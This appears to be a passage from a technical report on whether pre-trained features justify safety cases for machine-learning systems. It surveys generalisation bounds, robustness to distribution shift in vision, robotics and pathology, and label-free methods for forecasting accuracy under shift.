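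Both papers also assume that a perfect set of shared features exists and that the learner's model can represent it. Their general theorems require the inputs of all tasks to come from the same distribution. Du and colleagues give the example of using one collection of photographs for many tasks, each of which is to decide whether a picture belongs to a particular class. A new airport, camera or season breaks this condition. Du and colleagues relax it for linear features, but the source inputs must still vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The theorems also concern a frozen backbone, whereas the Stanford team fine-tuned its runway finder. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

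### Average error and rare, severe failures

All of these bounds limit the average error over the inputs, so the errors may all fall in one condition, as they do for the fog-blind detector. A model can meet such a bound and still fail on every image from a condition whose share of the images is no larger than the bound. The guarantee of 0.20 in the example above therefore allows total failure in any condition that covers a fifth of the images or less.

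The main theorem of Du and colleagues also averages over possible new tasks. Their bound for a single task can be up to *k* times higher, or ten times in the numerical example. Tripuraneni and colleagues define diversity using the worst-case task, but they still average the error over that task's inputs.

Safety requirements classify failures by their consequences. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis for an automated landing system, which allows a failure to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches, a wrong latitude once in 10 million and a wrong pitch angle once in a billion. An average error rate for the whole system would combine these failures. It would also be a rate per image, while the requirements set rates per approach.

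### Why bounds for large networks are usually too loose

Useful guarantees are hard to obtain for large networks even when the task and the distribution of inputs stay the same. Training selects one rule from all those the network could represent. The more rules there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by luck. A large network can even fit randomly assigned labels, so a perfect training score is little evidence by itself that the network will perform well on new inputs.

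A textbook formula makes this concrete. Suppose the trainable part of a model takes up *b* bits, so that there are at most 2 to the power *b* possible rules, and the chosen rule makes no mistakes on *n* training examples. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on new data from the same distribution is at most

(0.69*b* + 3)/*n*

With 100,000 training examples, the size of the trainable part makes an enormous difference:

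| What the developers train | Size in bits | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| A backbone of 20 million weights, at 16 bits each | 320 million | Over 200,000 per cent |
| A linear head of 1,536 weights, at 16 bits each | 24,576 | 17 per cent |
| A very small adapter | 80 | 0.06 per cent |

An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bound for the fully trained backbone is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds are often vacuous for large language models, mainly because these models have so many parameters.

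The other rows show an advantage of pre-training. Weights that were fixed before anyone saw the new data don't count towards *b*, however many there are. If developers leave the backbone frozen, only what they add counts.

### Recent bounds that are not vacuous

In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) build a model for a new task by mixing the weights of several existing models, so that training has to choose only the proportions. They obtained non-vacuous guarantees from as few as 100 examples, with models as large as Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. These guarantees are still weak by safety standards. Even if a model makes no errors on 100 examples, the tighter of their two formulas can't guarantee an error rate below about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of certificate as the first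 of many requirements for trusting AI in high-stakes uses.

Bounds on what a whole language model has learned remain loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures the error of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in bits per token (a word or part of a word). The model's measured error is 7.37 bits and random guessing scores 15.62, but the paper guarantees only that the error is at most 14.84. The measured error is equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, and the guaranteed limit to choosing among about 29,000 from a vocabulary of some 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the measured error is 6.43 bits, the guarantee is 13.60 and guessing scores 17.97. Both guarantees used 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the guarantee for GPT-2 Small was vacuous.

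The tightest guarantees come from very small changes to a capable model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies models that classify the outputs of other AI systems as safe or unsafe, a task similar to run-time monitoring. PAC-Bayes theory assigns every possible rule a weight before training and penalises rules with low weights more heavily. In the paper's version, rules with short descriptions get high weights, much as in the formula above, but the guarantee also allows for some training errors.

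One study adapted Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, by training one number for each of its 32 layers and storing each number in 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. The usual method also stores a 16-bit scaling factor for every layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. Sharing one factor across all the layers reduced this to 80 bits. Across five models, four benchmarks and two measures of error, this approach produced the tightest guarantee in all 40 cases, with little loss of accuracy. The size of the adaptation affected the guarantee more than the size of the underlying model did.

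This is the most encouraging theory available for a safety case, because it suggests that a guarantee can be meaningful even when the backbone is large. But by the simple formula, an 80-bit adapter would need about 580 million examples without a single error to support a failure rate of one in 10 million, and counting only severe errors would not reduce that number. The backbone must also already perform well, since an 80-bit adapter can't make a network recognise runways if the network's features don't already separate them from roads.

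The guarantee also requires the backbone to be independent of the examples used for certification. A backbone trained on much of the public internet can easily violate this, because its training data may have included those examples. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle in service. Lamb and colleagues require developers to recalculate the guarantee if the prompts or the AI system being supervised change. Aviation faces the same restriction. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls inputs that fit the distribution identified during development an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

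## How pre-trained features perform when conditions change

Theory guarantees little about new conditions, so support for premise 2, that features carry over to them, has to come from experiments. A pre-trained runway finder may do well at a new airport just because the airport is easy. To measure how much the pre-training contributed, an experiment must compare that model with one trained from scratch on the same runway images.

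### Early results and effective robustness

In 2018 researchers found that networks trained from scratch could often match the accuracy of pre-trained ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) reported in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pre-training has other benefits. They tested networks on images deliberately altered to cause errors, trained them on data with wrong labels or very uneven classes, and measured how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. Pre-training brought large gains on these measures even where it did not raise ordinary accuracy. Including altered images in the pre-training raised accuracy on such images to about 10 percentage points above the previous best result. Most of these tests involved attacks or damaged training data, so they provide little evidence about everyday changes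 such as a new camera or a new country.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), provided evidence on everyday changes. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that each picture's features match those of its caption. To classify a picture, a user lists the category names and picks the one whose text features are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot use because the model needs no training on examples from the task.

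The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Several other test sets use the same categories but different pictures:

- ImageNetV2 has new photographs, gathered by almost the same procedure.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions.
- ObjectNet has objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds.
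- ImageNet-A has photographs that an older network got wrong.

Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on test sets whose images differ from ImageNet's by up to 75 per cent. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6.

Comparing such drops is awkward when models differ in ordinary accuracy, because a model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on the other sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which tested 204 models, proposed a measure that removes this effect. The researchers first fit a curve, β, that converts the ordinary accuracy of conventionally trained models into their accuracy under shift. Then

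effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

One CLIP model trained for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) scored 68.34 per cent on ImageNet. The curve predicts that a conventional model with that score would get about 14 per cent on the sketches. The CLIP model got 44.78 per cent, about 31 percentage points above the prediction, and this difference is its effective robustness. The gain is large, but the model still got more than half of the sketches wrong.

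A poor model can still score well on effective robustness. Suppose a change in training cuts ordinary accuracy so far that the curve predicts 5 per cent accuracy under shift, and the model scores 10 per cent. Its effective robustness is 5 points, but it may be less accurate in both conditions than it was before the change. The 2020 study therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a training method causes, and requires both numbers to be positive. High effective robustness also matters for premise 3, because engineers can't use the curve to forecast the performance of a model that lies well above it.

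### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the training objective.

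To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The captions brought no extra robustness, and both models stayed close to the curve for conventional ones. In a second experiment, which used 15 million web pictures and no language model, they pre-trained on the images alone and then made crude labels by searching the captions for category names. This matched the performance of CLIP training on the same pictures. Earlier work had ruled out the quantity of data as the cause of CLIP's robustness, since training on a random sample of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of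 the training pictures was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that, across several backbones, CLIP models trained on varied web data were robust, while those trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their accuracy on the shifted test sets. So the pre-training method guarantees little by itself, and a safety case that relies on a backbone's robustness would need evidence about the data the backbone was trained on.

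### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Most products need more accuracy than zero-shot use provides, so developers adapt the model. When OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) examined this trade-off on ten distribution shifts in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They adapted each backbone by fine-tuning all of its weights, by training only a linear head on frozen features, or by training the head first and then fine-tuning everything.

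| Method | Average accuracy, familiar conditions | Average accuracy, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer who compared only the first two methods on familiar data would choose fine-tuning, which scores 7 points lower when conditions change. The largest difference was in models that learned categories from sketches and were then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where the frozen backbone scored 79.7 per cent and the fine-tuned one 55.5. Fine-tuning did better where the shift was slight, scoring 92.3 per cent on a close replica of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, compared with 82.7 for the frozen backbone. Fine-tuning can also score higher under shift when the pre-trained features are of lower quality.

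Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a small mathematical model. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers and the correct answer is twice their sum. The backbone already computes the ideal feature, the sum, so only a head that multiplies it by 2 is missing. In the training data, the second number is always zero.

Training only the head gives a weight of 2. The result is correct for every input, including those whose second number is not zero.

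Fine-tuning usually starts with a head that is random or zero and adjusts the head and the backbone together. If the head starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the head's weight rises to about 1.25 while the backbone's weight on the first number rises from 1 to about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model gets every training example right. But the backbone's weight on the second number is still 1, because that number is always zero in the training data and never affects the training error. Given the input (0, 1), the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because the backbone has changed only for the kind of input in the training data, and the head fits only the changed part.

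The researchers checked that real networks behave this way. On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal further than those of unfamiliar ones, by an average of 0.0188 against 0.0167. The difference is small, but in the direction the theory predicts. Stopping the training early does not solve the problem. The researchers chose the best stopping point and learning rate by looking at the shifted test data, which no developer could do for unforeseen conditions, but fine-tuning still reached only 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 per cent for the frozen backbone.

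Training the head first works because fine-tuning then starts with little error left to correct. In the numerical example, the head is already at 2, so the backbone doesn't change. In the animal experiment, this method changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

A newer remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the pre-trained weights and adds a correction of limited complexity. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) used it to find the doctored parts of photographs with DINOv3, a more recent model from the same family as the Stanford runway finder's backbone. LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every backbone size, and its accuracy fell less steeply when noise, blur or compression degraded the pictures. With a small training set, full fine-tuning collapsed. The paper attributes the difference to LoRA's preserving the general features, which fits Kumar and colleagues'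 account from four years earlier.

The Stanford team chose a low learning rate for its backbone as a precaution against the same problem. Only tests in new conditions can establish whether that was enough, because the score on familiar runway images could have improved even while the features were getting worse for unfamiliar ones.

### Extrapolation and biased data

Even careful adaptation may not help with every kind of shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model may fail in new conditions. It may have to extrapolate, as when a model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. Or its training data may be biased, containing a coincidental pattern that does not hold in the new conditions. If 90 per cent of the cats in the training pictures are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are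 outdoors, a model can score well by recognising the background. It will fail on outdoor cats, even though the training data included some.

Their theorem concerns a simple linear classifier that starts from pre-trained weights and continues training on the task's data. It splits the final weights into two parts:

final weights = part fixed by the task's data + part left over from pre-training

The left-over part covers only the directions in which the task's data don't vary. If every training picture is grey, for example, the weights for colour keep their pre-trained values. Where the data do vary, they alone determine the result. Pre-training can therefore fill gaps in the task's data, but it can't correct a false pattern that the data contain.

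Large networks are not linear classifiers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four artificial changes to ImageNet. Two required no extrapolation. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the category during training but not during testing, and in the other, the frequency of the categories changed. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to either. The other two introduced something new, random tints in one and upside-down pictures in the other, and pre-trained models had a clear advantage on both.

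Researchers also compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pre-trained models did much better than expected on sketches. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, the best of the 55 beat its expected accuracy by only 1.80 percentage points, a measure called effective robustness. Scale did not remove this limit, even though the largest of these models had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion captioned pictures. CLIP's smaller loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 is consistent with this, because CLIP was tested zero-shot and fine-tuning on ImageNet tends to reduce such advantages.

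Their remedy for bias is to repair the task's data. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, 24 per cent of the women are blond but only 2 per cent of the men, so a model trained to recognise blond hair learns to rely on gender. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on the whole collection added very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on just 64 pictures, half of them copies of the other half with only the hair colour changed, made it both accurate and robust. These pictures were all of women, yet the model also worked for men, because pre-training enabled it to extrapolate. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples.

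A better pre-trained backbone would not stop a runway finder from relying on the grass texture of one simulator. The team would have to discover that reliance and then break the link between grass and runways, for instance by rendering the same runways with different grass. On satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training and a data-rebalancing method corrected largely different errors, so a team could expect to need both.

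### Extrapolation or familiar pictures

A model extrapolates only when it faces conditions it has not seen in training. A model fine-tuned on photographs may do well on sketches because its pre-training data contained millions of sketches.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first searched for near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. They found them for 3.1 per cent of the sketches. A CLIP model was more accurate on sketches similar to its training data, correctly classifying 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart there and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate.

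The researchers then removed 8.3 million pictures from a reduced version of the collection, leaving a set no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.21 to 44.78 per cent. The model trained on this remaining set is the one in the worked example above, which kept about 31 points of effective robustness. In 2023 it therefore looked as though close copies explained little of CLIP's robustness and CLIP had learned features that generalise.

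A year later the same group corrected that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Removing sketches of a particular dog leaves all the sketches of other things, and at least 6.4 per cent of the earlier study's filtered collection, about 11 million pictures, were still renditions. The group therefore labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to recognise renditions, and used it to build a collection of 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. They trained one CLIP model on this collection and another on 57 million pictures drawn at random from the wider collection.

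| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 57 million pictures of all kinds | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, such as drawings and paintings, it lost nearly half of its accuracy on them but almost none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs alone would not close the gap. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues call the apparent generalisation of models trained on web data an "illusion".

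That conclusion is too strong for pre-training in general. The model trained on photographs kept its full effective robustness on shifted test sets made up of photographs, such as ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they had learned carried over. For a camera on an aircraft, shifts between kinds of photograph matter more than shifts to cartoons. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment for weather or lenses, such as training on a large collection with every foggy picture removed and then testing in fog.

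Results from current encoders fit the view that robustness depends on what pre-training covered. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP no more robust than conventional models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone with a linear head, had the best result on that set among the encoders it compares. The model only matched the other encoders on sketches and renditions, and it came close behind the best one on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

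*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that its detector of AI-made pictures, built on DINOv3, withstood blur, noise and compression better than rival methods. It gives DINOv3's training as a plausible reason, since that training rewards matching features for different views of one picture, including rescaled and blurred copies. With a frozen DINOv3 backbone, the detector also scored 98.8 on average on pictures from five image generators absent from its training data, and 96.9 on the hardest of them. This is strong evidence that features can carry over to new sources. However, the higher scores on the other four generators are no guide to how the detector would perform on a sixth.

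### Robots in altered surroundings

The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested pre-training on robot arms. The institute trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned copies of it for single tasks, such as slicing an apple. It compared these copies with models trained only on the single task. The comparison used about 1,800 physical trials, run in random order by people who did not know which model was in control, and over 47,000 simulated trials.

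Pre-training helped more when conditions changed. In the main simulated comparison, the pre-trained and fine-tuned model beat single-task models by a statistically significant margin on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 with altered lighting, textures, colours and camera settings. It also needed only a third to a fifth as much task data to match the single-task models. On one physical task, setting a breakfast table, it used 15 per cent of the demonstrations and beat a single-task model trained on all of them.

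In each of the two conditions, the robot did significantly worse with pre-training on one simulated task, and the task was different each time. Nobody predicted these exceptions, and an engineer relying on the average result would have been wrong about both tasks. Under normal conditions, the pre-trained robot turned a cup upside down in only 33.5 per cent of trials, and in 89 of 200 it never left its starting position. With altered surroundings it no longer froze, but pre-training made it worse at stacking plates.

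The study's design limits what it can show about premise 2. Both kinds of model used an image encoder from CLIP, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding pre-training on robot data to pre-trained vision. The institute also avoided changes that would make most trials fail, because those trials would have revealed little about how the models differ. It ran 50 physical trials for each task, model and condition, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. The institute warns that many robotics papers, which often use fewer trials, may be reporting noise.

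*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, to find which changes harm their performance most. It started from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best of these models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. It then changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the arm's starting pose. The success rate of one well-known model, π0, fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 per cent when the camera position changed and to 6.6 per cent when the arm started in a different pose.

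Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm to performance. On one group of tasks, a leading model did almost as well when the researchers removed the instructions altogether. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. The score stayed stable under rewording because the model was not using language at all, so a model can pass a stability test without following its instructions.

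Models have improved a lot since then. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0. *ΔWAM* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026) each introduced a model that also predicts how the scene will develop. The table gives success rates on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tested in 2025 | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | – |
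| ABot-M0, 2026 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM, 2026 | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| E0.5, 2026 | 84.4% | 83.7% | 98.5% | 88.8% |

E0.5 and ΔWAM have nearly the same overall score but different weaknesses. E0.5, which builds on a backbone for three-dimensional geometry, copes much better when the camera has moved, while ΔWAM copes much better with a new starting pose. ΔWAM also succeeds on only 58.4 per cent of tasks in which the objects have moved. A buyer who saw only the overall scores could not tell which model suited a factory where cameras get knocked out of position.

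How developers connect a backbone to the rest of the system also matters. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that scores 69.7 per cent on the altered tasks overall but only 9.8 per cent when the camera moves. The paper attributes differences in robustness between its model and related designs to how the signal from the pre-trained part reaches the part that controls the arm. Good features in the backbone therefore do not guarantee that the finished robot will use them.

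Safety engineers would also ask about equipment faults, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli list among the causes of covariate shift. Their examples include blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and software that mixes up units of temperature. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's set-up. Nine models succeeded on 93 to 98 per cent of the standard tasks. For the eight that completed every part of the test, success fell to 76.7 per cent with medium changes and 50.9 per cent with the largest. Moving the camera reduced success the most. Training for visual robustness did not help with calibration or timing errors, which is unsurprising because a late signal can look normal.

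These robot benchmarks show that pre-training on broad data is not enough to keep a robot working after its camera has moved. They don't include versions of the same models trained from scratch, so they can't show how much pre-training helped.

### Tissue slides from different hospitals

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and several groups have pre-trained foundation models on large collections of scanned slides. Slides vary between hospitals because of differences in staining, scanners and laboratory routine that are unrelated to the disease. Ideally, the models' features would capture the properties of the tissue and be unaffected by these differences.

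De Jong and colleagues, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), tested ten public models and found that all of them strongly encode which hospital an image came from. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier using the features could identify the hospital with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy for all but one model. Classifiers could predict the hospital from the features more accurately than the type of cancer.

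A feature that encodes the hospital does no harm if the diagnosis does not depend on it, so de Jong and colleagues looked at each image's neighbours in the feature space. Their robustness index compares how strongly neighbours match in biology with how strongly they match in hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, where biology begins to dominate. They also found that when the models mistook the type of cancer, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

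This is the bias problem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues in a medical setting. If one hospital supplies most of the examples of a rare cancer, its shade of stain predicts that cancer in the training data but is misleading at other hospitals. Pre-trained features may make this worse. Two crops from one slide share the same stain, so a training method that rewards matching features for the two crops can lead the model to record the stain. This complicates premise 1, because the stain is a real regularity in the images, and features that reflect real structure in the data can still be wrong for the task.

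*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB as a public benchmark that is built around the robustness index and covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a scale where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). The researchers also standardised the images' colours and corrected the features for differences between hospitals, but even combining the two did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

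Hospital effects have persisted through several generations of models, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still describes them as a feature of current ones. It used a new measure to rank 20 models on three benchmarks, and the rankings were similar, with a correlation of about 0.90. This helps developers choose a backbone, because a model that resists hospital effects on one set of slides will probably resist them on another. However, a particular hospital cannot use the rankings to predict how many diagnoses the chosen model will get wrong.

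### Which changes pre-training helps with

The size of the benefit depends mainly on what has changed and on what the pre-training data contained.

| What changes | Measured benefit of pre-training |
|---|---|
| Style of picture, with that style in the pre-training data | About 31 points of effective robustness on sketches |
| Style of picture, with that style left out of the pre-training data | Much smaller: accuracy on renditions is 22 per cent instead of 41 |
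| New photographs from nearly the same source | At most 1.8 points after fine-tuning |
| A coincidence in the task's own data breaks down | Close to none |
| Lighting, textures and camera settings around a robot arm | Significantly better on 10 of 16 simulated tasks, against 3 of 16 in normal conditions |
| Camera position, calibration or timing of a robot | Unknown, for lack of a comparison, but large losses remain |
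| Hospital that prepared a tissue slide | Unknown, but the features encode the hospital and errors follow it |

Premise 2 therefore holds on average for changes that the pre-training data covered and the task's data did not, provided that adaptation leaves the features intact. A team building a runway finder could use this result if it knew whether the backbone's training images included low sun, wet glass and snow-covered airfields, but it cannot check this with a closed model.

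## Whether failures on a new task can be forecast

According to premise 3, pre-trained features carry over consistently enough for engineers to forecast a system's behaviour before deployment. A system can perform badly and still satisfy this premise, as the fog-blind detector does. The relevant experiments therefore compare forecasts with outcomes, and a correctly forecast failure supports the premise.

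### A straight line from old conditions to new ones

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested over 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on held-out data from familiar conditions and on data from shifted conditions. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the familiar data, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many kinds of shift. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

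The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. If *z* stands for a transformed accuracy, the line is

*z*(new) = *a* × *z*(familiar) + *b*

The slope *a* and the intercept *b* depend on the shift. R² measures how well a line fits and is 1 for a perfect fit. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a close replica, R² was 0.995. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues would have allowed the accuracies to scatter widely.

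Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, a theorem about simple linear classifiers. It assumes that the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to anything the classifier has learned. The accuracies then lie close to a line, and they get closer to it as the number of values in each input grows. If the direction of the shift depends on what the model has learned, the accuracies may no longer lie close to a line. Pre-training can also lift a model above the line, because the broad data may contain information about the shift.

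In the experiments, models fine-tuned from ImageNet features were more accurate than models trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 replicas and the satellite images, but both groups stayed on the same line. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the pre-trained models followed a different line and lay closer to it than the other models did to theirs (R² of 0.881 versus 0.536). This is good evidence that pre-training can make performance easier to forecast as well as better. However, the line for the pre-trained models also seemed to depend on weight decay, a routine training setting, so a forecast made for one training recipe may not suit another.

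### Estimating accuracy without labels

To draw the line, developers need labelled images from the new conditions, and with those they could simply measure the accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. They looked at how often two networks give the same answer, which anyone can count without knowing the right one. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. The procedure has four steps:

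1. Train several networks on the familiar data and measure the accuracy of each on labelled images held back from training.
2. For every pair, count how often the two networks agree on the familiar images and on unlabelled images from the new conditions.
3. Apply the probit transform and fit a line to the agreement figures. If the points do not lie close to a line, discard the forecast.
4. Use the slope and intercept of that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into a forecast for the new conditions.

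Baek and colleagues measured an agreement line with a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205 for the shift from CIFAR-10 to one of its replicas. The networks in the table are hypothetical, but their figures follow that line.

| | Familiar images | Transformed | Transformed, new images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 95% | 1.645 | 1.205 | 88.6% |
| C and D agree | 90% | 1.282 | 0.893 | 81.4% |
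| A is correct | 93% | 1.476 | 1.060 (forecast) | 85.5% (forecast) |

The top two rows determine the line, which is then applied in the bottom row. Baek and colleagues also had the labels, so they could fit the true accuracy line, with slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216. That line gives network A an accuracy of 84.8 per cent, so the forecast is about 0.8 points too high.

A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's own record of agreement with the others, had an average error of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where the line held, and 3.9 points on the eighth, another replica of CIFAR-10. On two datasets where the line failed, the error was about 5 points, and rival methods did not do well there either. The check in step 3 is valuable because engineers can use it to tell when not to trust the forecast, which most rival methods don't allow.

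Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. Baek and colleagues found the match only in neural networks, and they write that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions. A safety case that used the method would rely on a pattern that has held in past benchmarks but is not fully understood.

### Heads that agree too much

The method needs networks that make different mistakes. Two products built on the same backbone may make the same mistakes, so Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the method still works for foundation models. In one experiment they froze a CLIP backbone and trained many linear heads on it. They varied one of three things: the heads' random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the sample of data used for training.

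Only random starting weights reliably produced a usable forecast. With the other two methods, the heads agreed almost as often on shifted images as on familiar ones, although their accuracy had dropped. In the example above, if A and B still agreed on 95 per cent of the new images, and C and D on 90 per cent, the fitted line would wrongly forecast no loss of accuracy, and the forecast for network A would stay at 93 per cent.

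On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, the average error in estimated accuracy was 15 per cent of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37 per cent with reordered data and 36 per cent with different samples. If the true accuracy were 60 per cent, those errors would be about 9, 22 and 22 percentage points. This is another example of the common-cause problem, in which agreement between components that share a backbone is weak evidence that they are right.

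With well-chosen sets of models, the method's errors stayed below 7 per cent of the true score on language tasks and ranged from 2 to 18 per cent on image tasks. These results exclude shifts where agreement did not follow a line closely. The method was also unreliable for models used zero-shot. Saxena and colleagues advise developers not to use it as their only signal.

Most other label-free methods rely on the model's confidence. One sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 93 per cent accurate, 93 per cent of familiar images lie above the threshold. If 80 per cent of the new images lie above it, the forecast accuracy on those images is 80 per cent.

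*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, including agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods did well on artificial damage such as added noise, which earlier studies had used most often. They generally failed on natural shifts, which are the relevant kind for a runway finder and in this benchmark include new camera locations, backgrounds and groups of people. Many of the models had started from pre-trained weights, some of them CLIP's, so pre-training had not eliminated the problem.

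*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to the methods taking all their evidence from the model under test, even though the shift may bias that model's outputs. The paper adds a separate foundation model as a reference, which is sensible as long as the product and the reference do not share a backbone.

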